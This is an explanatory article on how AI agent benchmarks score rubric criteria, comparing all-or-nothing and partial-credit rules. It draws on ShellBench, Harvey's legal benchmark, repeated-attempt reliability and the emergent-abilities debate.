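# All-or-nothing rubric scoring for AI agent tasks, and what a leaderboard average then measures

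## How agent work is graded against a rubric

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, reading files, using software tools and making changes. Researchers compare agents by giving them the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and ranking them on a leaderboard by average score. Many tasks end in a letter, a spreadsheet or a plan, which can't be checked against a single right answer. Each of these tasks has a rubric, which is a list of yes/no statements about the result, called criteria. A judge, either a person or another language model, marks each criterion as passed or failed.

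A scoring rule then combines the verdicts into one number. Under all-or-nothing scoring, called all-pass grading in some benchmarks, a task scores 1 if every criterion passes and 0 otherwise. Under partial-credit scoring, a task scores the share of its criteria that pass, sometimes with more weight on important ones. An agent that tends to get most of a task right but one detail wrong will have a high average under partial credit and a low one under all-or-nothing scoring.

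### What the agent receives and what it hands in

Harbor's *Overview*, which documents a file format for agent tasks, divides a task into an instruction, an environment and a test script. The instruction is the written request. The environment is a self-contained computer with the files and applications the task needs. After the agent stops, the test script checks the result and records a numerical reward.

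The grade depends on the state of the computer at the end, which can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A harness is the software that lets a language model take actions such as opening a file or sending an email. The same model can score differently in different harnesses, so a benchmark result describes the model and harness together. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that runs the tasks and collects the grades, but "harness" alone usually means the agent's harness.

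Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench*, a benchmark of everyday errands, from about 10.5 million anonymised requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. They grouped the requests by similarity, had a language model discard incoherent groups among the 250 largest, and turned the remaining 233 into short scenarios. Developers then built a realistic workspace around a scenario and wrote the task. Two annotators checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers each had to accept the finished task independently.

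Of the resulting 100 tasks, ten have outputs that ordinary code can test, and the other 90 have rubrics. The rubrics contain 721 criteria, with 5 to 13 per task. Koc and colleagues label 340 of these as correctness criteria, which require the work to be right, and 381 as safety criteria, which require the agent to avoid a harmful or prohibited step. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion of both kinds. The requests are short, with a median of 43 words, but the workspaces are cluttered. The rubric-graded tasks have a median of 188 files each, and some include phishing emails or outdated records.

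In one task, the user wants a single dinner recommendation for a group that evening, written as a short text note. The note should rule out the restaurants that nearly fit and name the files that support the decision on budget and timing. The agent gets 180 files, including a saved web page that lists one restaurant as open and an email from that restaurant announcing a private hire. Two branches of another restaurant have similar names. One guest has a shellfish allergy and another cannot eat sesame. The rubric has four correctness criteria, including that the note recommends the right restaurant and treats both allergies as hard constraints. Its five safety criteria include not repeating a friend's private family news and not proposing a time that clashes with the user's evening commitments.

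### Why graders split the work into criteria

A computer can compare a short answer with a stored one, but this works badly for a note or an edited document, because good versions can differ in almost every word. The simplest alternative is to have a judge read the whole thing and give it a mark. Education researchers call this holistic grading, in contrast to analytic grading, where the judge assesses each criterion separately. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes both terms from that literature, along with a definition of a rubric as a coherent set of criteria plus descriptions of the levels of performance on each. Benchmark rubrics like ShellBench's keep the criteria but allow only two levels for each.

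Judges apply different standards when they give a holistic mark. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found this with unsolved biomedical questions, which have no answer key. Language-model judges that scored answers along a few abstract dimensions had no fixed reference point, and their scores correlated at only 0.35. Jeong then had a strong model write five to eight concrete criteria for each question, such as a mechanism the answer must mention or an uncertainty it must acknowledge, and froze the list before grading. The correlation between judges rose to 0.82. That figure measures agreement between models, and Jeong left the comparison with medical experts for later work.

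*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a language model for company use, reports how often a judge agreed with human annotators on content-generation tasks. The baseline judge compared two answers side by side and picked a winner. Its agreement with the annotators was a Cohen's κ of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge marked both answers pass or fail on a list of criteria before giving its overall verdict, κ rose to 0.79.

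Yes/no verdicts also seem easier to reproduce than graded ones. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 open-ended research requests. Three language models judged whether responses met the criteria, once with the options "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", and once with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Their agreement with human experts, measured by an accuracy score called macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three options and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Some of that gain is expected, because two graders match more often when they have fewer labels to choose from.

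Splitting up a rubric does not guarantee better grading, however. In tests on student essays and instruction-following, Huynh and colleagues found that simplifying the model judge's prompt did not reliably bring its ratings closer to human ratings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five model judges on several kinds of material, including news summaries and medical conversations. On both of these, presenting the existing guideline as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among the judges. The researchers then had a model rewrite the sub-criteria that the judges disagreed on most. On the summaries, this made the judges agree with each other more than they had under the original guideline, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

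Jeong's 0.82 shows that the judges were consistent, but this last result is a reason not to assume they were also right. The two experiments also differed in what they changed. Jeong replaced vague dimensions with facts specific to each question, while Han and Kim, on the summaries, split up general guidance that was the same for every item. Making the criteria concrete may matter more than splitting them into more pieces.

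### How a judge reaches a verdict

In ShellBench, the judge is an agent. Koc and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, which opens the submitted file, or the application where the answer was saved, and grades one criterion per turn. Each criterion has a written pass condition, and the judge does not see the reference answer. If no criterion fails but the judge finds one ambiguous, the attempt counts as unresolved and does not pass.

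Other benchmarks give the judge more evidence. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) consists of 184 personal errands on a simulated desktop belonging to one fictional user. The judge runs once per criterion, and each time it receives the agent's complete list of actions and every screenshot in order. This costs more, but it lets the judge check the agent's steps as well as the final result.

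Anthropic likewise recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a task, and suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information, so that it does not invent a verdict. Separate calls can also reduce the effect of a criterion's position in a long prompt.

A model's verdicts match a person's more often on some benchmarks than on others. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, two human reviewers independently graded 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single model judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time on average. The model therefore agreed with a person about as often as another person did, but still differed on roughly one criterion in ten.

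### The two rules in symbols

Suppose a rubric has n criteria, and write the verdicts as c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, each equal to 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The partial-credit score P is their mean:

P = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

If the authors assign weights w₁, …, wₙ that are positive and add up to 1, the score becomes a weighted mean:

P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

The all-or-nothing score A is the product of the same verdicts:

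A = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

A single zero makes the product zero. For example, a dinner note that meets eight of its nine criteria, all equally weighted, gets P = 8/9, or about 0.89, but A = 0. If the failed criterion carried 30% of the total weight, P would fall to 0.70, and A would still be 0 because weights have no effect on a product of zeros and ones. A note that meets only one criterion also gets A = 0.

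The all-or-nothing score A is 1 when the partial-credit score P is 1, and 0 otherwise, so A never exceeds P.

Benchmarks calculate partial credit differently. Sharma and colleagues give some criteria negative weights, so that an answer loses points for listed errors, and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights. Jeong weights criteria from 1 to 3, allows a half-point verdict, and counts a question as solved once its score reaches 0.5. A published "solve rate" can therefore include questions on which the agent missed some criteria.

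Some well-known benchmarks make only one final check per task, so averaging and all-or-nothing scoring give the same result. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, compares a short answer with the correct one, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the final database with a goal state. A database comparison can be as strict as an all-or-nothing rubric, since one wrong entry fails the task, but it doesn't produce separate verdicts that could be used to calculate partial credit.

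Software benchmarks are closer to all-or-nothing rubrics. In SWE-bench Verified, as Anthropic describes it, an agent fixes a bug in a real program, and the fix is accepted only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do. The benchmark uses many checks, but code decides whether each one passes.

### From task scores to a leaderboard average

For a benchmark of m tasks, each rule gives its own average:

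criterion pass rate = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ) / m

all-pass rate = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₘ) / m

The criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria passed per task, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which every criterion passed. Jang and colleagues report a weighted criterion pass rate, which they call "rubric score", and an all-pass rate, which they call "perfect rate". The best of the six models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rubric score of 81.8% and a perfect rate of 55.4%. An open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, scored 42.5% and 7.6%.

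The criterion pass rate above takes the average within each task first and then across tasks, so every task counts equally. Another method is to pool the criteria, dividing the number passed on the whole benchmark by the total number of criteria. Pooling gives long rubrics more weight. With rubrics at the two ends of ShellBench's range, one of 5 criteria and one of 13, the difference can be large:

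| Agent | Passed on the 5-criterion task | Passed on the 13-criterion task | Averaged within tasks first | Pooled | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| Y | 0 | 13 | 50% | 72% | 50% |

Pooling the criteria puts Y far ahead, even though each agent completed one task and failed the other entirely. A rubric is often longer because its author divided the work more finely, which is a poor reason for a task to count more. A reader who sees "72% of criteria passed" needs to know which method produced that figure.

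Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so many benchmarks run each task several times. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass. Under all-or-nothing grading, it equals the all-pass rate when each task is attempted once. When tasks are attempted several times, it is the average of A over all attempts, so an agent that passes a task on two of three attempts gets two-thirds of a point for that task. Koc and colleagues scheduled three attempts at each task for every pairing of model and harness at each of three effort settings. Their December 2026 revision covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models, up from 53,100 attempts by 12 models in the November version.

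## What the average means under each scoring rule

Two agents can rank in opposite orders under the two rules. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with ten criteria each. Agent A meets nine criteria on every task, while Agent B meets all ten on six tasks and five on the other four.

| Agent | Six of the tasks | The other four | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 on each | 9 of 10 on each | 90% | 0% |
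| B | 10 of 10 on each | 5 of 10 on each | 80% | 60% |

Agent A meets 90 criteria in total and agent B meets 80, so A leads under partial credit. But A misses at least one criterion on every task, while B completes six tasks in full, so B leads under all-or-nothing scoring. Knowing one average limits the possible values of the other but doesn't determine it.

### How far apart the two averages can be

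Suppose a benchmark has m tasks with n equally weighted criteria each, and an agent's criterion pass rate is p. The agent has failed m × n × (1 − p) criteria. Every failed task contains at least one failed criterion, so there can't be more failed tasks than failed criteria. Dividing by m gives a share of failed tasks of at most n(1 − p), so the all-pass rate is at least 1 − n(1 − p), or 0 if that number is negative.

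The upper limit is p itself. The all-or-nothing score never exceeds the partial-credit score on any task, so its average can't either. Together:

max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ all-pass rate ≤ p

An agent reaches the lower limit when its failed criteria are spread over as many tasks as possible, as agent A's are. It reaches the upper limit when it meets either all or none of the criteria on each task. With ten criteria per task and a criterion pass rate of 97%, the all-pass rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If the rubrics differ in length, the lower limit still holds with n set to the length of the longest rubric.

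Conversely, if an agent's all-pass rate on tasks with n criteria is a, its criterion pass rate lies between a and 1 − (1 − a)/n. Agent B has an all-pass rate of 60% on ten-criterion tasks, so its criterion pass rate could be anywhere from 60% to 96%.

### If criteria fail independently

Getting a single prediction out of p requires an assumption about where the failures fall. The simplest is that every criterion passes with probability p, whatever happens to the others. The probability that all n pass is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For tasks with 60 criteria:

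| Criterion pass rate | Failed criteria per task, on average | Lowest possible all-pass rate | All-pass rate if criteria are independent | Highest possible all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 95% | 3 | 0% | 4.6% | 95% |
| 97% | 1.8 | 0% | 16% | 97% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 40% | 55% | 99% |

The second column shows why high criterion pass rates go with low all-pass rates. An agent that gets 97% of 60 criteria right makes nearly two mistakes per task on average, so a task with no mistakes is unusual. When failures are rare, pⁿ is close to e^(−n(1−p)), which depends only on the average number of failures per task, n(1−p).

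The formula also assumes that all criteria are equally hard. If an agent always passes nine criteria and never passes the tenth, p is 90% and the formula gives an all-pass rate of 35%, but the true rate is 0. On any task, the all-pass rate can't be higher than the pass rate of the hardest criterion. Koc and colleagues report that 518 of 846 attempts at the dinner task in ShellBench failed only because the note didn't name all the required source files. That criterion alone limited the all-pass rate to at most 39%. The actual rate was 26%, although 828 attempts chose the right restaurant.

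### When failures bunch together

Failures often come in groups because one mistake can make an agent fail several criteria. If an agent takes its dates from an outdated calendar, the proposed time, the travel plan and the booking may all be wrong. If it never saves the requested file, it fails every criterion. Koc and colleagues found that 940 of 84,600 attempts failed every criterion, and they treat this as a sign that the agent left nothing to grade.

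Concentrating failed criteria in fewer tasks raises the all-pass rate without changing the criterion pass rate, p. For example, 100 tasks with ten criteria each and a p of 90% have 100 failed criteria in total. If every task has one failure, the all-pass rate is 0%. If failures are independent, it is about 35%. If all the failures fall in ten tasks, it is 90%.

Bunching can also happen without a chain of mistakes, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent passes each criterion with probability 99% on four-fifths of the tasks and 54% on the rest. Its criterion pass rate is still 90%. But it gets through about 90% of the easier tasks without a failure and almost none of the harder ones, so its all-pass rate is about 72%, roughly twice the 35% above. This happens because pⁿ is a convex function (its graph curves upwards), so the average of pⁿ across tasks is at least as large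 as pⁿ calculated from the average p.

ShellBench's published totals allow a rough check of whether failures bunch in the same attempts. Of all attempts, 48.3% met every correctness criterion and 82.9% failed no safety criterion. If correctness and safety were unrelated, about 40% of attempts would have done both, but 42.9% did. About 23% of attempts that failed on correctness also failed on safety, compared with 11% of those that got everything correct. Part of this association comes from pooling strong and weak models, since weak models are more likely to fail on both. The association is modest, but the totals don't show whether failures bunch among the correctness criteria or among the safety criteria.

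### The effect of rubric length

For a fixed criterion pass rate, a longer rubric leaves more chances to fail. The table below assumes independent criteria.

| Criteria per task | All-pass rate when 97% of criteria pass | Criterion pass rate needed for an all-pass rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 87.1% |
| 13 | 67% | 94.8% |
| 57 | 18% | 98.8% |

The rows for 5 and 13 criteria match the shortest and longest rubrics in ShellBench. An agent with the same chance of meeting each criterion would pass a noticeably larger share of the tasks with short rubrics than of those with long ones. The problem is larger across benchmarks, where an all-pass rate of 18% on one and 86% on another could reflect the same accuracy per criterion.

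Using a benchmark's average rubric length in the formula underestimates the all-pass rate when the lengths vary. If half the tasks have 5 criteria and half have 57, the expected all-pass rate at p = 97% is 52%, with most of the passes coming from the short rubrics. If every rubric had the average length of 31, the rate would be 39%.

### Splitting, duplicating and adding criteria

The number of criteria in a rubric depends partly on how its author words it. The dinner task has a single criterion for the shellfish and sesame allergies, but the author could have written one for each. Splitting the criterion would not change the all-or-nothing score, because the single criterion passes exactly when both separate criteria would pass.

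Under partial credit the score moves. Suppose a note meets the other eight of the nine criteria:

| What the note does | Partial credit, one allergy criterion | Partial credit, two allergy criteria | All-or-nothing score, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both allergies | 9/9 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 1 |
| Respects only the shellfish allergy | 8/9 = 89% | 9/10 = 90% | 0 |
| Ignores both | 8/9 = 89% | 8/10 = 80% | 0 |

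The author can prevent some of this by dividing the original criterion's weight between the halves. A note that accounts for neither allergy then loses the same number of points as before. A note that accounts for only one still scores higher than before, because the original criterion gave no partial credit.

Duplicating a criterion has a similar effect. The copy doesn't change the all-or-nothing score, because each verdict is 0 or 1 and multiplying either number by itself changes nothing. Partial credit, however, counts the criterion twice. An agent that meets three of four criteria scores 75%. Repeating the criterion it failed lowers the score to 60%, and repeating one it passed raises it to 80%. Few rubric authors would copy a criterion word for word, but two criteria that nearly always pass or fail together have much the same effect. All of this assumes the judge marks the overlapping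 criteria consistently.

Duplicated criteria also make the independence formula predict too low an all-pass rate, because it counts each copy as another chance to fail. The actual rate depends on the number of separate ways to fail, which can be much smaller than the number of criteria. A 60-criterion rubric with a lot of overlap may behave like one with 20 independent criteria.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, adding a criterion that can fail even when the others pass multiplies the task's score by another 0 or 1. On the same work, this can lower the all-pass rate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Removing a criterion can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Under partial credit, either change can raise or lower the score. For example, adding a criterion that everyone meets, such as "the file opens", raises an agent with three passes out of four from 75% to 80% but doesn't change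 its all-or-nothing score.

### Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Suppose successive versions of an agent improve by two percentage points each time, on tasks with 60 independent criteria:

| Version | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 93% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 97% | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |

On a chart of all-pass rates, the first three versions look almost useless and the fifth looks like a breakthrough. Small benchmarks exaggerate this contrast. An agent with a criterion pass rate of 90% has an expected all-pass rate of 0.2%, and it would score exactly zero on a benchmark of 100 such tasks about 84% of the time.

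This argument became well known through a debate about "emergent abilities", which large language models have and smaller ones lack, and which seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right, the expected accuracy is about q to the power L. This is the independence formula with tokens in place of criteria.

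"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring rule can make gradual improvement look abrupt, using arithmetic questions and the GPT-3 family of models. When the whole answer had to match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared abruptly in the largest models. When the same answers were scored by the number of tokens that would have to change, the improvement was gradual. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The paper also created a jump on purpose, by training networks of increasing size to classify images. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size, but it rose sharply when success meant classifying several images correctly in a row.

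Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, and that their results do not rule out genuine emergence. Later work has found cases their explanation doesn't cover. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tracked models during training on two sets of multiple-choice exams. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. The probability the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point.

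*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, the models formed separate clusters of good and bad performers, even under a continuous measure of error. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a possible mechanism in small models, described in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The rise coincided with changes in which earlier tokens the model drew on. Transplanting the new attention patterns into the earlier copy recovered most of the improvement.

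Researchers also disagree about whether the smoother measures are the right ones. If the correct sum is 8,214, counting wrong digits gives an answer of 1,214 nearly full marks, although it is off by 7,000. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the numerical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across a large collection of tasks. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the test's threshold for a jump, despite the large rise at the last step.

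A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. On a rubric-graded benchmark, the criterion pass rate helps distinguish the two cases. If it rose steadily while the all-pass rate jumped, multiplying pass rates across criteria is enough to explain the jump. If both jumped together, the agent may have learned something that many criteria depend on, and the way the scores were combined is not the whole explanation.

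Similar effects can mislead readers about which tasks agents are improving on. *CurveShift* (2026) examined results on tasks of different lengths, where recent gains seemed to have shifted towards harder tasks. A simple model with one steadily rising ability score reproduced most of that pattern, because agents had little room left to improve on the easy tasks. On a separate set of programming problems, the shift towards harder ones appeared real, and the strongest reasoning models led it.

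### Repeated attempts

Pass^k applies the all-or-nothing rule to attempts as well as criteria. An agent tries each task k times, and the task counts as passed only if every attempt passes. For a task with 13 criteria and three attempts, all 39 verdicts must be passes. If the agent's chance of passing a task on one attempt is r, its chance of passing all k independent attempts is r^k. The benchmark's Pass^k is the average of these results over all tasks.

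A common shortcut is to raise the overall pass rate to the power k instead. On ShellBench, 42.9% of single attempts passed, and 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.429 is 7.9%. Koc and colleagues report that agents in fact passed all three attempts 26.5% of the time. At least one of the three passed 59.9% of the time, where the shortcut would give 81%. From these published figures, it is possible to work out how often agents passed exactly once or twice:

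| Passes out of three attempts | Expected if attempts were independent and equally hard | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 26.5% |

With equally hard attempts, mixed results would be the most common. On ShellBench, two-thirds of the groups of three were unanimous.

Some of this gap comes from averaging over 19 models of very different strength, but cubing each model's pass rate before averaging raises the prediction only from 7.9% to about 10%. The gap also appears for a single model in a single harness. GPT-6 Astra in the Pi harness passed 65.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would pass three in a row 27.8% of the time, but the observed figure was 52.7%. Its pass rate hardly changed between effort settings, so differences in effort can't explain the gap either.

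Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between tasks, since an agent tends to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) sets out the statistics behind this. In one of its examples, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of the tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, so its overall pass rate is 35%. Cubing 35% gives 4.3%, but cubing the two chances separately and then averaging over the tasks gives 13.4%, even though every attempt is independent of the others. Unequal task difficulty raises Pass^k through the same convexity effect that raises the all-pass rate.

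Koc and colleagues point out that the grading can contribute too. If an agent always leaves out the same source file, or a judge always misreads the same criterion, the attempts will fail together. The published totals can't separate these causes from real differences in difficulty.

Raising a model's single-attempt pass rate to the kth power underestimates how often it passes all k attempts at a task, and the gap grows quickly with k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt passed only if every check on the final records passed. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts, which gives an estimate of about 0.03% for 20 attempts, but it passed all 20 on 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It passed 51.7% of single attempts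 and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but passed all 20 attempts on only 10.9%.

Two agents with similar pass rates can therefore have quite different Pass^k scores, and can even rank in the opposite order. In the Pi harness on ShellBench, Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of single attempts and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 54.6%, but Gemini passed all three attempts 41.7% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Muse. Gemini failed slightly more often, but its failures were concentrated in fewer groups of three attempts.

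Changing the conditions of a test can alter Pass^k while barely changing the chance of at least one success. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the simulated services that agents relied on fail at random. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts stayed about the same, while the share they solved all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. A random fault can make one attempt fail without affecting the other two, and Pass^k counts a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds.

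Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks like those of Li and colleagues. Its single-attempt pass rate rose in all five business areas, in one of them from 47.9% to 62.4%. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts showed no statistically significant change. The training seems mostly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

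## The case for all-or-nothing scoring

People who favour all-or-nothing scoring argue that nearly complete work can still be of little use to the person who asked for it. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, gave this reason when it released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. Health care researchers had made a similar case twenty years earlier.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

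*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Their rubrics have more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. The benchmark has since grown to 1,749 tasks and over 100,000 criteria, according to Mercor's leaderboard page, *Harvey LAB*.

Each task imitates an assignment that a law firm partner would give a junior lawyer. The agent gets a request (50 words on average) and a folder of client documents, some irrelevant, and has to hand in a finished piece of legal work. The criteria reflect what a partner or client would check, including facts, citations, deadlines, dollar amounts and formatting.

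One task concerns the purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Some of its contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which take effect if the company gets a new owner and might, for example, let a customer cancel. The agent has to find these provisions in a data room, the collection of company documents that lawyers review before a deal. This one holds eight material contracts and other files such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent then writes a memo for the deal team and the board that analyses each contract, rates the severity of each risk and recommends what to do about it.

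The documents contain nine planted legal issues. The rubric has 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. One of the simpler criteria requires the memo to report that the exclusive Pinnacle licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require it to give the total financial exposure, put the necessary consents and waivers on a single timeline, and reconcile contracts that define "change of control" differently.

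An agent completes the task only if it meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues call a report that covers eight risks out of ten "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful. A missed risk might change the economics of the deal, force the team to redo the analysis before closing, or emerge after closing.

Partial credit could make such a memo look good. An agent that misses one issue and gets everything else right fails four to nine of the 57 criteria and scores between 84% and 93%. An agent that finds all nine issues but gets one detail wrong in each also scores 84%. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't distinguish these memos either, but neither gets a mark that suggests it is ready to send.

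Artificial Analysis, which tests models on 120 private LAB tasks, also uses the all-pass rate as its main measure, citing the high standard that professional legal work has to meet. Vals AI, another evaluator, publishes the criterion pass rate as well. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who writes for LawNext, cautions that Harvey itself sells legal AI, and that its team consulted research partners but chose what counts as good legal work.

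### Criteria as complements

Economists call two goods complements when each is worth more alongside the other. In the extreme case, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, one is worth almost nothing alone. All-or-nothing scoring treats the criteria in a rubric as extreme complements. If complete work is worth V, and A is the all-or-nothing score, then:

value = V × A

Partial credit instead treats each criterion as a separate contribution. With P as the partial-credit score:

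value = V × P

Suppose a memo meets 55 of its 57 criteria. Under the first formula, fixing one failure adds nothing, and then fixing the other adds the memo's whole value. Under the second formula with equal weights, each fix adds 1/57 of the value.

If the first formula is right, the all-pass rate estimates the share of tasks on which the agent's work is usable as delivered. Mercor similarly interprets LAB scores as showing how often an agent gets everything right, "not how close it came". The criterion pass rate doesn't measure usable work under this formula, because a client gets no value from a memo that meets 90% of its criteria. Interpreting the all-pass rate this way also requires that the rubric include everything important and that the judge's verdicts be correct.

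Parts of the Crestview memo do behave like complements. Total financial exposure is added up across the contracts, so overlooking one costly provision makes the total wrong. A timeline of required consents can mislead the deal team if it omits one. Whether to buy is also a single decision, and one unknown liability could change it, however well the memo covers the others.

Other parts fit the assumption less well. An accurate account of the Pinnacle licence is still useful if the agent overlooks a different contract. The argument about missed risks also doesn't obviously apply to formatting, since a misplaced heading is unlikely to change a company's price.

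### The cost of finding what is missing

The main objection is that a lawyer can correct the memo. If an agent finds eight of the nine issues and a lawyer adds the ninth in an hour, the draft has still saved most of the work. Grupen and colleagues seem to accept that incomplete work can have value, since they expect lawyers to delegate work and then review it. They also want LAB to show where agents can do "all, some, or none" of a task, but an all-pass rate can't separate "some" from "none".

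Adding a missing issue to the memo is quick only once the lawyer knows what the issue is. A wrong dollar amount is fairly easy to catch, because the lawyer can compare it with the contract. But if the memo doesn't mention a provision, the lawyer has to read the contract to find out whether the provision doesn't exist or the agent overlooked it. Some omissions are obvious, such as a missing section on one of the eight contracts, but a lawyer may notice an unreported conflict between two definitions only by reading both contracts closely. Ruling out omissions can therefore mean repeating much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. Grupen and colleagues give no figures for how long this takes.

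How much this reply matters depends on whether the firm would check the memo anyway. Suppose a full review takes five hours and catches everything, while sending out an incomplete memo causes a loss equivalent to 100 hours on average. If the agent's all-pass rate is a, skipping the review leads to an expected loss of 100 × (1 − a) hours per memo, which is less than five hours only if a is above 95%. The firm therefore needs the all-pass rate to decide whether to skip the review. The criterion pass rate would be a poor substitute because, on tasks with 57 criteria, a criterion pass rate of 99% is compatible with any all-pass rate from 43% to 99%.

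Below the threshold, the firm reviews every memo. The lawyer spends five hours looking for omissions whether or not there are any, so a complete memo saves only the time needed for repairs. If those repairs are quick, a nearly complete memo is worth almost as much as a complete one. Law firms are probably in this position now, since the highest LAB score on Mercor's leaderboard is 27.4%. The time spent searching is a good reason to look at the all-pass rate before letting an agent work unchecked, but a weaker reason to give no credit for drafts that a lawyer will review anyway.

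### Safety failures in otherwise correct work

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards helps less when the agent acts on its own, because nobody can take back private information once the agent has emailed it to the wrong person. On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues report that 4,560 of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion (11.2%) failed at least one safety criterion. A benchmark that graded only correctness would have passed them all.

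Many of these attempts could still score high if the rubrics added safety criteria but gave partial credit. ShellBench's rubrics have 5 to 13 criteria, so an attempt that fails one would score between 80% and 92%. In the dinner task, a note that recommends the right restaurant and handles the allergies correctly, but repeats a friend's private family news, can meet eight of the nine criteria and score 89%. A note that keeps the news private but omits a source file can also score 89%, although most users would probably mind the privacy mistake much more.

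Averaging across tasks makes the failure even harder to see. Suppose every task has nine criteria, and an agent reveals private information on one task in ten but meets every other criterion. Its criterion pass rate is 98.9%, while its all-pass rate is 90%.

The published totals don't show how many safety criteria each of the 4,560 attempts failed, so some would have scored well below 80% under partial credit. Koc and colleagues also did not measure how serious the failures were, and a failed criterion can be an omission with no immediate consequence. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that required the agent's plan to account for a school pickup, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup.

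The judge's safety verdicts can be wrong in both directions. When people rechecked a sample, they confirmed only 10 of 17 safety failures, which suggests that the judge wrongly failed some of the 4,560 attempts on safety. They also confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes, but ShellBench has far more safety passes than failures, so even this low error rate may mean that the judge missed many real failures.

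These results are a good argument against letting correct work make up for a safety failure. They are a weaker argument for treating a missing citation the same way, because a benchmark could cancel a task's credit for safety failures alone.

### All-or-none measurement in health care

In 2006, Nolan and Berwick proposed in *JAMA*, a medical journal, that health care providers count the patients who received every element of the care they needed. This rule, which they called all-or-none measurement, is all-or-nothing scoring applied to patients instead of tasks.

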